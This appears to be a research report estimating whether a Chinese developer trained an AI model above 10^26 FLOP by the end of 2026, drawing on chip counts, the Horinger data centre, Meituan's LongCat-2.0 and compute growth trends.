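The figure of 43,000 comes from solving the hardware formula for the number of chips, and 10^25 FLOP takes a tenth as many, about 4,300. Doubling either the utilisation or the duration halves the requirement. For 10^26 FLOP, the number of H100s is:

| Utilisation | 60 days | 90 days | 120 days | 180 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 98,000 | 65,000 | 49,000 | 33,000 |
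| 30% | 65,000 | 43,000 | 33,000 | 22,000 |
| 40% | 49,000 | 33,000 | 24,000 | 16,000 |
| 50% | 39,000 | 26,000 | 20,000 | 13,000 |

Training entirely in 8-bit arithmetic would at best halve these numbers, to about 22,000 H100s for a 90-day run at 30% utilisation. In practice, some calculations stay at higher precision, and faster arithmetic leaves the chips waiting longer for data. Denain and Wu assume an 8-bit speed for the H800 that is only about 1.5 times its 16-bit speed, which would raise the requirement to 28,000.

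The number of physical chips needed depends heavily on the type. The table assumes a 90-day run at 30% utilisation and uses each chip's 16-bit peak speed. Most of these speeds come from *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* (Blablová and Rahman, 2025). The 16-bit speed for the Ascend 950 is taken as half its 8-bit speed.

| Chip | 16-bit peak (trillion FLOP/s) | Chips for 10^25 FLOP | Chips for 10^26 FLOP |
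|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia B300 | 2,500 | 1,700 | 17,000 |
| Nvidia H100, H200 or H800 | 989 | 4,300 | 43,000 |
| Ascend 910C | 752 | 5,700 | 57,000 |
| Ascend 950 | About 500 | 8,600 | 86,000 |
| Ascend 910B | 376 | 11,400 | 114,000 |

The 950 can also train in an 8-bit floating-point format, which would ideally halve its figure to 43,000. According to Cunningham, the 910C does not natively support that format. DeepSeek works around this by converting finished models to 8-bit integers to run them, but this method is much harder to use for training.

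### Horinger

*What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) estimates that about 105,000 Ascend 910Cs and 8,000 910Bs are operating at Horinger. It puts the total at 81,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90% interval of 36,000 to 141,000. At 30% utilisation, the whole site could complete a 10^26 FLOP run in about 48 days.

Nobody outside Huawei has counted the chips, so Cottier and Bye estimated the number, starting with satellite images of the cooling equipment on the roofs. They used the type, size and number of cooling units to calculate how much heat each building can remove, and therefore how much power its computers can draw. They then inferred which chips fill the racks from Huawei's chip sales, with a four-month lag between sale and installation. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*, the site's entry in a data-centre directory, also assumes that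 about 76% of rack capacity is in use, the reported rate for the surrounding district. Each step adds uncertainty, and the bottom of the interval is less than half the central estimate.

Epoch AI's figure of 81,000 H100-equivalents is the site's 8-bit speed divided by that of one H100. The figure also holds for a 16-bit run, because a 910C has about 76% of an H100's speed at either precision.

The site's layout matters more. Horinger has three zones, and the North zone has too little cooling to hold many powerful AI chips. Three AI buildings are in operation, with Building 1 in the West zone and Buildings 4 and 5 in the South zone. Epoch AI's running totals for the site imply about 19,000 H100-equivalents in Building 1, 22,000 in Building 4 and 40,000 in Building 5.

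| Chips used | H100-equivalents | Days for 10^26 FLOP | Finish if started on 18 August 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole site | 81,000 | 48 | 5 October |
| South zone | 62,000 | 63 | 20 October |
| Building 5 alone | 40,000 | 98 | 24 November |
| Whole site, at the bottom of the interval | 36,000 | 108 | 4 December |

A developer would therefore not have to connect the zones, but if it did, the link would need a lot of capacity. Suppose each zone trains its own copies of a model with 10 trillion parameters, 300 billion of them active, in batches of 100 million tokens. The run would take about 56 trillion tokens, or 560,000 batches, and the whole site would process one batch every 7.5 seconds. After each batch, the zones would have to exchange their corrections for all 10 trillion parameters. At two bytes each, that is 20 terabytes in each direction, which would take more than 50 optical links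 of 400 gigabits per second running constantly. Engineers could build that between two parts of one campus, but there is no public evidence that Huawei has.

The opening dates leave enough time for a run of 10^26 FLOP before 2027. A satellite image from 18 August 2026 shows Building 5 in operation, and from then until the end of the year the site could do about 2.8 × 10^26 FLOP. Buildings 1 and 4, which together have 41,000 H100-equivalents, could already have done about 10^26 FLOP between 12 May and 18 August. Both dates come from images in which cooling fans appear to be turning. A building may have opened before its image was taken, and turning fans don't prove that every rack was full. Epoch AI expects a fourth building to open around 22 December, too late to matter for 2026.

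The biggest doubt is whether any one customer has had access to enough of the site's capacity. Huawei owns the chips, and Cottier and Bye think the campus probably serves many users. To finish 10^26 FLOP in 90 days, one developer would need 53% of the estimated capacity. Running from 18 August to 31 December would lower that to 36%. According to Huawei documents, the servers are designed mainly for training and running large models, so a big training customer is plausible. However, no developer has publicly linked a run of this size to Horinger.

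Cottier and Bye reviewed other large Chinese data centres and found two that probably match or slightly exceed Horinger: Huawei's Wuhu campus and one run by the data-centre company VNET. SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee has about 14 times Horinger's computing power and, at the same utilisation, could do 10^26 FLOP in three and a half days.

### Z.ai's gigawatt site

Z.ai, formerly Zhipu, has reportedly built a data centre with a much larger nominal capacity. Bloomberg reported in the summer of 2026 that the company had finished a 1-gigawatt site equipped only with Chinese chips and had switched part of it on, according to Tom's Hardware's *Z.ai powers up a 1-gigawatt AI data center*. The report relied on one unnamed person, who did not give the location, cost or chip supplier but said that Z.ai had also built or was operating several clusters of more than 10,000 chips each. The Next Web's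 *A Chinese AI lab just built a giant data centre* gives the same account and adds that the site is for training Z.ai's GLM models.

Horinger has about 480 H100-equivalents per megawatt of computing equipment. At that density, a gigawatt would hold around 480,000 H100-equivalents, or 630,000 Ascend 910Cs. Huawei had sold about 907,000 910Cs to all its customers by the end of March 2026, so Z.ai would have needed more than two-thirds of them. At Horinger's estimated cost per megawatt, the site would have cost about $38 billion. Z.ai has raised billions of dollars from its share sales, but nothing close to $38 billion is on record. The gigawatt figure must therefore be the capacity the site could eventually support, and most of the site was probably empty when Bloomberg reported on it.

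But a small part of the site would be enough for a 10^26 run. At Horinger's density, 43,000 H100-equivalents take about 90 megawatts, or 9% of a gigawatt. Neither article reports how much capacity Z.ai had switched on, so we can't tell from the headline figure whether it passed 90 megawatts.

The reported clusters are better evidence of what Z.ai could do at the time. Ten thousand 910Cs at 30% utilisation would take 51 days to reach 10^25 FLOP and about 17 months to reach 10^26. Tom's Hardware also reports a claim that Z.ai trained GLM-5.2 entirely on Ascend chips. If that run took around 6 × 10^24 FLOP, one such cluster could have completed it in a month. To reach 10^26 FLOP in 90 days, Z.ai would have to combine almost six of these clusters in a single run.

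### What Meituan did with 50,000 chips

LongCat-2.0 is the best evidence of what a large cluster of Chinese chips does in practice. Meituan released it on 30 June 2026, and Shen (2026), in *Meituan debuts China’s biggest AI model trained on local chips*, reports that no larger Chinese model had been trained on domestic hardware. It is a mixture-of-experts model with 1.6 trillion parameters. The number it uses varies from 33 billion to 56 billion depending on the token, with an average of about 48 billion. Meituan's *LongCat-2.0*, the model card, puts the training data at more than 35 trillion tokens. So:

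6 × 48 billion × 35 trillion ≈ 1.0 × 10^25 FLOP

This is almost exactly the lower threshold of 10^25 FLOP. *训练全程由国产芯片完成，美团万亿级参数大模型 LongCat-2.0 发布* (杨, 2026), a launch-day article, gives the training data only as more than 30 trillion tokens, which would make the minimum 8.6 × 10^24 FLOP. The model card's token count is consistent with this and more specific.

Meituan says it used a cluster of 50,000 domestic chips but doesn't name the maker. 杨 lists fixes to HCCL, Huawei's software for communication between chips, among Meituan's engineering work, so the chips were very probably Huawei Ascends. Meituan also disclosed that each chip had less memory than an H800, which has 80 gigabytes. Cunningham therefore rules out the 910C, which has 128 gigabytes, and concludes that Meituan used the 910B, which has 64, or a similar chip.

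Meituan's 50,000 accelerators may instead be 25,000 Huawei 910Cs, if Meituan counted each processor die as an accelerator. A 910C has two dies in one package, with 64 gigabytes of memory for each. Meituan grouped its chips into "superpods" of up to 48 machines, and at eight chips per machine that makes 384, the size of Huawei's CloudMatrix system, which consists of 910Cs. This reading would fit both the superpod size and the memory per accelerator. Either way, the cluster has about 19,000 H100-equivalents of computing power, less than half of what is required for 10^26 FLOP in 90 days.

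Meituan did not publish its utilisation, but its other figures allow an estimate. 杨 reports a steady throughput of more than a trillion tokens a day, which comes to:

1 trillion × 6 × 48 billion ≈ 2.9 × 10^23 FLOP per day

This throughput is about 67 trillion FLOP/s per chip across 50,000 chips, or 18% of a 910B's peak. The true figure may be a little higher, because the throughput is a minimum. At a trillion tokens a day, 35 trillion tokens take 35 days, which agrees with the "more than a month" in Tabbit's *LongCat-2.0 Official Technical Blog* (2026), a second-hand summary of Meituan's engineering notes. Cunningham assumes 30% utilisation while the cluster is making progress, allows for time lost to failures and restarts, and gets a similar result of 1.7 million accelerator-days, or about 33 days.

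At its reported speed, Meituan's cluster would take about 350 days to reach 10^26 FLOP. At 18% utilisation, a 90-day run would need about 72,000 H100-equivalents, or 95,000 Ascend 910Cs, instead of 43,000 H100-equivalents. Horinger would still be large enough, but the whole site would take about 80 days instead of 48. The South zone would take 105 days, finishing on 1 December if it had started on 18 August. Building 5 alone could no longer finish in 2026.

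### How far have software and reliability improved?

A very large Ascend cluster would probably have low utilisation. Huawei's chips use its own software, CANN, which appeared more than ten years after CUDA, Nvidia's equivalent. Blablová and Rahman report that developers find CANN unstable and poorly documented, with frequent crashes, and that Huawei sends teams of engineers to major customers to help move their training code. They also write that domestic chips are prone to defects and are scattered among many developers. Their data include 130 Chinese language models from 2017 to 2024, more than 90% of which were trained on Western hardware.

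Weaker chips also make the cluster harder to run, because more of them are needed. A 10^26 FLOP run in 90 days takes 57,000 910Cs even at 30% utilisation, seven times as many chips as Huawei used for Pangu Ultra. At the same failure rate per chip, failures would be seven times as frequent, and a single slow or failed machine can delay thousands of others. In a CloudMatrix system, all 384 chips can exchange data at full speed, but 57,000 chips would fill almost 150 such systems, with slower links between them. Huawei planned a larger system of 8,192 chips for the fourth quarter of 2026. Epoch AI notes that Huawei can't give every pair of chips in it a full-speed connection, so performance will depend on how well the software keeps heavy traffic between neighbouring chips.

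The case that Chinese developers have largely overcome these problems is stronger than it was a year ago. Meituan reports that it never had to return to an earlier saved version of LongCat-2.0 because training had gone wrong. Its engineers wrote operations that give identical results every time, which makes hardware errors easier to find, and added automatic recovery from faults. According to 杨, they reduced the daily failure rate by more than 70% and raised utilisation by half. Those gains are hard to interpret without the starting values, and outsiders can't verify them. But the model's weights are public, and Meituan's figures for tokens, chips and time are consistent with each other.

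Other developers have also used Ascends for demanding work. *Huawei-led team claims it post-trained DeepSeek's 1.6-trillion-parameter model* (James, 2026) reports that a team used 1,000 910Cs to train the model further, adjusting all its parameters. This is some evidence that the software can handle such training, but little evidence about scale, since 1,000 910Cs would do less than 2% of a 10^26 FLOP run in 90 days.

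Epoch AI also describes how the software gap could close. Nvidia's software is good partly because leading developers keep putting it to demanding use, which exposes its faults. Chinese developers who are short of Nvidia chips now have a reason to do the same with Huawei's software, and many of them publish their methods. Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*, an account of a Shanghai AI conference, found that Chinese laboratories had adapted to the shortage but had spent engineering time making models work on domestic chips.

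A run of about 10^25 FLOP on Ascend chips therefore looks repeatable, but one ten times larger on such chips is still unproven. Meituan could have used more compute by training for longer, but reaching 10^26 FLOP in a normal length of time would take about 190,000 of its accelerators at the efficiency it achieved. The newer 950DT comes too late to make a difference in 2026. Cunningham estimates that 27,000 of them could do a run the size of Kimi K3's, which he puts at 2.4 × 10^25 FLOP, in 90 days. At that rate, a 10^26 FLOP run would take about 110,000 chips over the same period.

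### What DeepSeek's founder told investors

Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, gave a more optimistic view of Huawei's chips at a private investor meeting in May 2026. A transcript spread online in July. One published version, *梁文锋投资者交流会* (虎嗅网, 2026), warns that it was made with speech recognition and AI editing, doesn't distinguish between speakers and may contain wrong numbers. The content is probably genuine. *梁文锋3小时44分钟闭门会聊了什么？* (李 and 温, 2026) reports that an institutional investor in DeepSeek vouched for it, and *DeepSeek pauses fundraising after founder's leaked comments go viral* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the company suspended its next funding round after the leak.

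According to the transcript, DeepSeek had the equivalent of about 20,000 "H" chips, presumably H100s or H800s. DeepSeek would need 195 days to reach 10^26 FLOP using all of them at 30% utilisation, but less than three weeks to reach 10^25. TechNews' *DeepSeek 創辦人梁文鋒放話華為一年就可擺脫輝達，美中差距只在算力* (2026) adds that Liang said this computing power could support only models on the order of 10 billion parameters. He must have meant active parameters, since DeepSeek V4 Pro has 1.6 trillion parameters in total and 49 billion active.

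Pilz and Khan's December estimate for DeepSeek is more than four times as high, at about 88,000 H100-equivalents. DeepSeek raised more than 50 billion yuan (about $7.4 billion) between the two dates, according to 华尔街见闻's *4小时、118个回答，梁文锋内部交流回应一切*, and could have bought or rented many more chips. Liang may also have left out some rented capacity, or one of the two figures may be wrong. If his figure is right for May, DeepSeek could not have done a 10^26 FLOP run in the first half of the year without using nearly all its chips.

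Liang also said that Huawei had allocated DeepSeek about 16,000 chips from the 950 series. He thought the poor reputation of Chinese chips' software could be reversed within a year. According to the summary in 凤凰网科技's *梁文锋3万字融资会议实录（金句版）* (2026), he sees production capacity, not software, as the bottleneck. His opinion deserves some weight because DeepSeek had earlier failed to train a model on Ascends, so it had reason to be sceptical. But he was mostly describing the future, and his remarks don't establish that DeepSeek had pretrained a flagship model on Huawei chips.

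He also compared the 16,000 chips to about 4,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell generation. Cunningham finds this four-to-one ratio reasonable for answering users, which depends heavily on memory speed. For training, he estimates that one GB300, a system version of the B300, does as much as eight to ten Ascends. The 16,000 chips would then match 1,600 to 2,000 GB300s, about a tenth of what a 90-day run of 10^26 FLOP needs. Cunningham concludes that the Ascends could plausibly serve DeepSeek's users and handle much of its reinforcement learning. He thinks DeepSeek and Moonshot still keep their Nvidia chips for their most important training runs.

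### Why a developer's largest run is much smaller than its fleet

Even a developer with enough suitable chips rarely uses most of them for one model. Denain and Wu compared what three companies spent on computing for research and development with the cost of the final training runs for their released models. The spending beyond those final runs went to smaller experiments, synthetic data generation, and models the companies never released.

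| Company | Period of spending | Research compute spending | Share for final runs | Research H100-equivalents needed for 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% | 111,000 |
| Z.ai | Mid-2024 to mid-2025 | $216 million | 12.3% | 87,000 |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% | 47,000 |

The last column, calculated from the shares, gives the number of H100-equivalents a company would have to use for research all year, at 30% utilisation, for its final runs to total 10^26 FLOP. A single run of that size would require more if the company also trained other models that year, because the shares cover all of a year's releases.

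MiniMax, a Shanghai company, appears to spend an unusually large share on final runs, but that share depends on a rough estimate for its video generator, Hailuo 02. Without the Hailuo models, the share falls to about 12%, with a 90% interval of 6% to 24%. Denain and Wu had expected companies behind the frontier to spend relatively more on final runs because they need fewer experiments of their own. MiniMax fits that pattern and Z.ai doesn't, but three companies are too few to show whether the pattern holds.

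Companies chose these shares and could change them. A developer that cared enough about one model could postpone experiments and give it most of the research cluster for three months. This would be a considerable risk, because the experiments show whether a design will work at full size.

Serving users takes up another large share of the chips and is difficult to interrupt. Cunningham estimates that DeepSeek's paying customers use 3 to 10 trillion tokens a day, and that 16,000 Ascends running mostly DeepSeek's smaller V4 Flash model could handle 11 to 17 trillion. Existing demand would therefore occupy between a fifth and nine-tenths of those chips. Moonshot stopped accepting new subscriptions after launching Kimi K3, saying it wanted to reserve computing power for existing members. A company in that position would have to turn away more customers to free chips for a bigger run.

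Domestic chips can help with a 10^26 run even if they do none of the training. ByteDance and Tencent have said they plan to use Huawei chips to serve users and keep their Nvidia chips for training, according to Blablová and Rahman. Each Ascend chip used to serve users frees some Nvidia capacity for training, and the run itself avoids the problems with very large Ascend clusters because it uses Nvidia chips.

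ByteDance has the most room for a run of 10^26 FLOP. If it has around 200,000 H100-equivalents for training and research, a 90-day run of that size would occupy just over a fifth of them, though ByteDance would need enough chips of the same type in one place. The run would use about 5% of ByteDance's training and research compute for the year, roughly half the share that OpenAI used for its final training runs in 2024.

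## When do growth trends say a Chinese run passes 10^26 FLOP?

Growth trends put the first Chinese run above 10^26 FLOP between July 2025 and early 2028, depending mostly on the starting model. The 2025 dates are extrapolated from Doubao-pro and GLM-4-Plus, whose compute estimates are doubtful, and those dates passed without any known run of that size. Extrapolating from the better-documented Pangu Ultra and Kimi K3 gives dates in 2027.

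### How fast has Chinese training compute grown?

The growth rate comes from a regression that Epoch AI ran on a snapshot of its model database from 7 January 2025. The training compute of leading Chinese language models had grown by a factor of 2.9 a year since October 2021, compared with 4.8 a year for models developed elsewhere. Epoch AI counted a model as Chinese if at least one of its developers was headquartered in China, so the trend covers Chinese developers' runs wherever they took place.

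The snapshot had 2,233 models with both a date and a compute estimate, 485 of them Chinese. Most were far too small to be informative about the largest runs, so Epoch AI kept only the rolling top ten, meaning models that were among the ten largest in their group (Chinese or other) when they came out. It then narrowed these to language models and multimodal models (which also handle images or other media) released since 2018. That left 49 Chinese models and 60 others. Choosing the top ten before removing other kinds of model excluded early language models that were much smaller than the largest AI systems of their day. Epoch AI also left out models fine-tuned separately from another model, since including them would have counted the same large run twice.

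Constant yearly growth appears as a straight line when the logarithm of compute is plotted against time. Epoch AI tested whether a line with a break in it would fit better, trying every month that left at least ten models on each side. It compared the results using the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), a score that rewards a close fit and penalises complexity:

BIC = k × ln(n) − 2 × ln(L)

Here L measures how well the line fits, n is the number of models, and k is the number of quantities the fit can adjust. A lower score is better. With 49 models, each extra adjustable quantity adds about 3.9 to the score, so a break has to improve the fit by more than that to be worth including. For the Chinese models, the preferred fit changed slope in October 2021. For the other models, it was a single straight line.

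The break came a year before the United States barred sales of A100-class chips to China, so the ban is unlikely to have caused it.

The choice of 2.9 was close. The Chinese fit with the lowest BIC had a sudden jump in April 2021, followed by growth of 3.5 times a year. Epoch AI arrived at 2.9 because, when two BIC scores were within 2 points of each other, it preferred the fit that better predicted models left out of the data, or the simpler fit if the prediction errors were within 5%.

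| Version of the analysis | Growth per year, China | Growth per year, elsewhere | Years for a tenfold increase, China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top ten, preferred fit | 2.9 | 4.8 | 2.2 |
| Largest model only | 3.1 | 4.2 | 2.0 |
| Top ten, lowest BIC | 3.5 | 4.3 | 1.8 |

The growth rate for the largest model only is the most relevant to passing 10^26 FLOP, because the first Chinese run to do so will be the largest Chinese run to date. However, that rate is based on very little data, since the series includes only models larger than all their predecessors. The three Chinese growth rates are close enough that the choice between them hardly matters here.

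### From a growth rate to a date

The time until a run passes 10^26 FLOP is:

years = ln(10^26 ÷ starting compute) ÷ ln(growth per year)

Compute would have to grow fourfold from Doubao-pro's 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP to reach 10^26. At 3.1 times a year, that would take about 1.2 years. ByteDance presented the model in May 2024, so the crossing would come in August 2025. It would come in September 2025 if compute grew 2.9 times a year, and in June 2025 if it grew 3.5 times a year.

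| Starting point | Compute (FLOP) | Date | Growth per year | Years to 10^26 | Crossing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4-Plus | 3.6 × 10^25 | August 2024 | 3.1 | 0.9 | July 2025 |
| Doubao-pro | 2.5 × 10^25 | May 2024 | 3.1 | 1.2 | August 2025 |
| Pangu Ultra | 1.07 × 10^25 | April 2025 | 3.1 | 2.0 | April 2027 |
| Kimi K3 | 3 × 10^25 | July 2026 | 3.1 | 1.1 | August 2027 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 3.4 × 10^24 | December 2024 | 3.1 | 3.0 | December 2027 |
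| Fitted line for the top ten | About 3.2 × 10^24 | January 2025 | 2.9 | 3.2 | Spring 2028 |

The level of the fitted line is a reconstruction from Epoch AI's figures. Epoch AI put the Chinese line about two years behind the line for other models, which is a factor of 8.4 at a growth rate of 2.9 times a year. The ten largest non-Chinese models released by January 2025, on Epoch AI's later list of models above 10^25 FLOP, have a geometric mean training compute of 2.7 × 10^25 FLOP. Dividing that by 8.4 gives 3.2 × 10^24 FLOP, almost the same as DeepSeek-V3's training compute. The result could easily be off by a factor of two, which would move the crossing date by about eight months.

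The first Chinese run above 10^26 FLOP should come before the fitted line reaches that level. The line runs through the middle of the top ten, so it reaches 10^26 when a run of that size has become typical for a leading Chinese model.

Errors in the starting compute move the crossing date much more than errors in the growth rate. If compute grows 3.1 times a year, a starting estimate that is off by a factor of 3.1 moves the date by a year. The average error of benchmark imputation, a factor of 2.2, moves it by about eight months. An estimate that Epoch AI labels "Confident" could be wrong by enough to move the date almost a year in either direction, and a "Likely" one by enough to move it two years. Kimi K3's range of 1 × 10^25 to 8 × 10^25 FLOP gives crossing dates from September 2026 to July 2028.

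The regression is much less sensitive to such errors because it averages over many models. Epoch AI imputed compute for 11 models in its data and found that including them did not noticeably change the results. An extrapolation from Doubao-pro or GLM-4-Plus uses the growth rate of the whole dataset but starts from one model's uncertain compute estimate.

### How do the runs of 2026 compare?

If Chinese training compute had grown 3.1-fold a year from Doubao-pro's level, the largest Chinese run by early December 2026 would be about 4.5 × 10^26 FLOP, similar to Epoch AI's estimate for xAI's Grok 4. Starting from GLM-4-Plus gives nearly the same figure. The largest well-documented Chinese run, Kimi K3's, used about a fifteenth of that compute. ByteDance may finish its reported model before the end of the year, but the middle estimate for it is only 8 × 10^25 FLOP.

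The other starting points fit much better. Growth at 3.1 times a year from Pangu Ultra implies 4.5 × 10^25 FLOP for July 2026, within a factor of two of K3's estimated 3 × 10^25. The January 2025 regression implies about 1.6 × 10^25 for the same month, which roughly matches the Chinese runs of 2026. K3 is at nearly twice that level, and Meituan's LongCat-2.0, released two weeks earlier, is at about two-thirds of it.

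The measured growth rate of the largest Chinese training runs since 2024 depends on which model is the starting point. Training compute grew about 9% a year from Doubao-pro to K3, 2.3x a year from Pangu Ultra to K3, and about 4x a year from DeepSeek-V3 to K3.

Individual developers also scale up in jumps. Moonshot used roughly ten times as much compute for K3 as for K2 a year earlier. A trend of 3.1 times a year is therefore a poor guide to exactly which month a run will pass 10^26 FLOP. The extrapolations from K3 and Pangu Ultra reach 5.0 × 10^25 and 7.5 × 10^25 FLOP by 31 December 2026. A Chinese developer would have to exceed the trend by a factor of 1.3 to 2 to pass 10^26 by then, which would not be an unusually large jump.

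### Why did no known run arrive in 2025?

The simplest explanation is that the 2024 starting points were too high. This is likely for GLM-4-Plus, given the errors in benchmark imputation and the size of Zhipu's budget. It is less certain for Doubao-pro, whose estimate may wrongly count inactive parameters.

The compute estimates for GLM-4-Plus and Doubao-pro also look suspiciously high against the fitted line. In January 2025, the largest non-Chinese model with a compute estimate, Google's Gemini 1.0 Ultra at 5 × 10^25 FLOP, was a little under twice the middle of the non-Chinese top ten. GLM-4-Plus would have been about 11 times the reconstructed Chinese line, and Doubao-pro about eight times. If two Chinese companies really were that far ahead of all the others, neither gained much lasting advantage from it. If Doubao-pro used a tenth of its parameters on each token, its true compute would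 be 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP, close to the line.

A real slowdown could also explain the missing run, and good evidence suggests that pretraining stalled for a while. Most well-known Chinese models of 2025 used between 3 × 10^24 and 5 × 10^24 FLOP of training compute. *Dissecting the Kimi K3 Technical Report* says that K3's technical report also describes such a stall. If the Doubao-pro estimate is right, the largest Chinese runs shrank in 2025 before growing again.

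Chinese developers had less compute than their American competitors. In January 2026, Lin Junyang, the technical lead of Alibaba's Qwen team, said that American laboratories had one to two orders of magnitude more compute, according to eWeek's *China’s AI Industry Confronts Compute Gap With US*. Epoch AI found that Anthropic alone spent more than ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Zhipu combined.

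The national figures are less extreme. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that China acquired about 10% of the AI computing power added worldwide since 2022, including chips it made itself. That is close to the regression's result for January 2025, when the middle of the Chinese top ten was about 12% of the level elsewhere. Epoch AI also estimates that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, roughly a third of the country's total. That total is many times what one 10^26 run needs, so a chip shortage probably slowed Chinese developers more through how many chips each company had, and how it chose to use them, than through the national total.

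Slower growth in the supply of new chips also makes the old growth rate harder to sustain. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, the computing power of AI chips sold worldwide each quarter has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024, down from roughly six times in 2023. Developers can make their largest runs grow faster than their chip supply only by giving those runs a larger share of the chips or training for longer. Much of China's new supply comes from Huawei, but Epoch AI's best guess, based on a study of Chinese AI job postings, is that laboratories rarely use domestic chips to pretrain large models.

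The remaining possibility is that a Chinese developer passed 10^26 FLOP without disclosing it. The industry as a whole now discloses less than it used to. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer publish parameter counts or dataset sizes, according to Fudan University's summary of the 2026 AI Index, an annual survey of the field.

The American figures show the effect too. Epoch AI lists Grok 4, from July 2025, as the largest known training run, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, and estimates that the largest runs worldwide grow fivefold a year, with a 90% interval of four to six. If that growth had continued, the largest run by December 2026 would be nearly 5 × 10^27 FLOP. Either American developers have slowed down sharply despite their huge new data centres, or outsiders can no longer estimate the biggest runs. The second seems more likely, so the lack of a known Chinese run above 10^26 FLOP is weaker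 evidence that none has happened than it would have been in 2024.

But secrecy can't explain much of the Chinese shortfall. Several of the leading Chinese developers publish their models' weights, which reveal the active parameter count and make a very large hidden run implausible for those models. A secret run would most likely belong to ByteDance or Alibaba, whose flagships are closed. To stay on the trend from Doubao-pro, ByteDance would need about 195,000 H100-equivalents for 90 days at 30% utilisation, which is nearly all the compute it is likely to have for training and research. A hidden run just above 10^26 FLOP would need less than a quarter of that and is much more plausible, though ByteDance's reported plans of August 2026 are evidence against it.

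Overestimated starting points therefore probably explain most of the gap between the 2025 dates and what happened. The stall in pretraining explains most of the rest, though its importance depends on how much compute ByteDance used to train Doubao-pro in 2024. The slowdown was severe if ByteDance used 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP, but Chinese developers may never have fallen behind the trend if it used a tenth of that.

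Doubao-pro's active parameter count would be the most useful single piece of evidence, and ByteDance would lose little by publishing it now that the model is obsolete. The number of tokens Moonshot trained K3 on would help at the other end of the period, since most of the uncertainty in the estimate of K3's training compute comes from not knowing it.

Company accounts could help distinguish a real slowdown from secrecy. Epoch AI finds that a dollar spent on AI chips has bought 49% more computing power each year since 2023. A company whose training runs grow 3.1 times a year therefore has to roughly double its spending on them each year, or more if export controls keep it from buying the best-value chips. Flat research spending would point to a real slowdown. If research spending kept doubling while the company's known models stayed the same size, the money must have gone to experiments or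 to models it did not release.

The Z.ai and MiniMax accounts that Denain and Wu used end in 2025, so they do not cover the runs of 2026. Z.ai's figure also includes only computing services bought from other companies. If Z.ai moves its training to its own data centre, its reported spending could fall while its computing power rises. Neither set of accounts covers ByteDance, the company that matters most here.

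### Why the worldwide projection doesn't settle the Chinese count

Epoch AI's May 2025 projection of about 30 notable models above 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2027 could suggest that at least a few would be Chinese. The projection has no variable for country, however. Its first step is to estimate the largest training run in each year:

largest run = investment in chips × computing power per dollar × duration

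In the median scenario, investment grows about 3x a year, computing power per dollar about 1.3x, and training duration about 1.13x. Training compute therefore grows about 4.4x a year, close to the 4.6x that Epoch AI uses for the trend.

Epoch AI next estimated how much compute the runs below the largest one would use. From 2010 to 2024, a few models each year came close to the largest run and most used far less compute. Epoch AI adjusted this historical distribution to match the expected number of models with more than a tenth of the largest run's compute. It then projected the total number of notable models per year, which grows by 18% a year in the median scenario. It drew that many models at random from the distribution and counted those above 10^26 FLOP. Repeating the draws produced a range of counts for each scenario.

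The Chinese share of an earlier count gives a rough estimate of how many models will be Chinese. Four of the 33 models (12%) on Epoch AI's mid-2025 list of runs above 10^25 FLOP were Chinese. The same share of 30 models would be three or four. If each of the 30 independently had a 12% chance of being Chinese, there would be only about a 2% chance that none were.

That calculation is far too confident, because developers with fewer chips are rarer among the largest training runs. When Epoch AI compiled the list, only Grok-3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 had estimates above 10^26 FLOP, and the one for Claude Opus 4 was speculative. More than 20 of the non-Chinese models on the list came out before Pangu Ultra, which would be China's first model above 10^25 FLOP if the three earlier Chinese estimates are all too high. Thirty models above 10^26 FLOP with no Chinese model among them would resemble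 what may have happened at 10^25.

The projection of 30 is also hard to check because it covers publicly announced models whose compute can be estimated, and American developers now often publish too little to allow an estimate. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, a similar forecast from the Centre for the Governance of AI, gives a wide range even for the lower threshold, from 103 to 306 models above 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028. When Epoch AI tested a simplified version of its method on past data, predictions two years ahead were off by an average of five models a year. That error is larger than the number of Chinese models anyone could reasonably expect above 10^26 FLOP by the end of 2026.

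## Do efficiency gains make a 10^26 run more likely or less?

Efficiency gains probably make a Chinese run above 10^26 FLOP somewhat more likely over the next few years, but they hardly affect the chance of one in 2026. A cluster does the same number of FLOP in 90 days however good the training method is, so better methods affect the size of a run only if they change how many chips a developer gives to one model or for how long. Better methods also let Chinese developers build models that compete with those from much larger American runs, so a strong Chinese model is poor evidence of a large run.

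### Effective compute

Effective compute is training compute multiplied by the gain from better algorithms and data, relative to a fixed earlier method:

effective compute = training compute × efficiency gain

Suppose a developer finds a method 2.5 times as efficient as its old one and uses it for a run of 4 × 10^25 FLOP:

4 × 10^25 × 2.5 = 10^26

The resulting model should be about as good as one trained with 10^26 FLOP using the old method. But the thresholds apply to the operations a developer performs, so this run reaches only 40% of 10^26 FLOP.

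An effective-compute figure means little without its baseline. The run in the example has an effective compute of 4 × 10^25 FLOP relative to its own method, but the figure would be thousands of times higher relative to the methods of ten years ago.

### What Moonshot claims for Kimi K3

The factor of 2.5 in the example comes from Moonshot AI, which claims this gain for K3 over K2 in the abstract of its technical report. According to Neurohive's *Kimi K3 Review*, a summary of the full report, K3's method reaches the same validation loss as K2's with about 2.5 times fewer FLOP. Validation loss measures how badly a model predicts text that the developer kept out of training. Developers usually make such comparisons by training a series of models with each method, plotting loss against compute, and reading off how much compute each method needs for a given loss.

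Moonshot credits the gain to several changes. K3 uses the more efficient attention in three-quarters of its layers, and a technique called Attention Residuals lets each layer draw directly on the output of much earlier layers. K3 also uses a smaller share of its experts per token than K2, and Moonshot refined its training settings and data. SemiAnalysis puts the gain from Attention Residuals alone at 1.25 times, with an overhead of about 4% when the model is split across groups of chips. If the gains multiply, the other changes together account for a factor of two.

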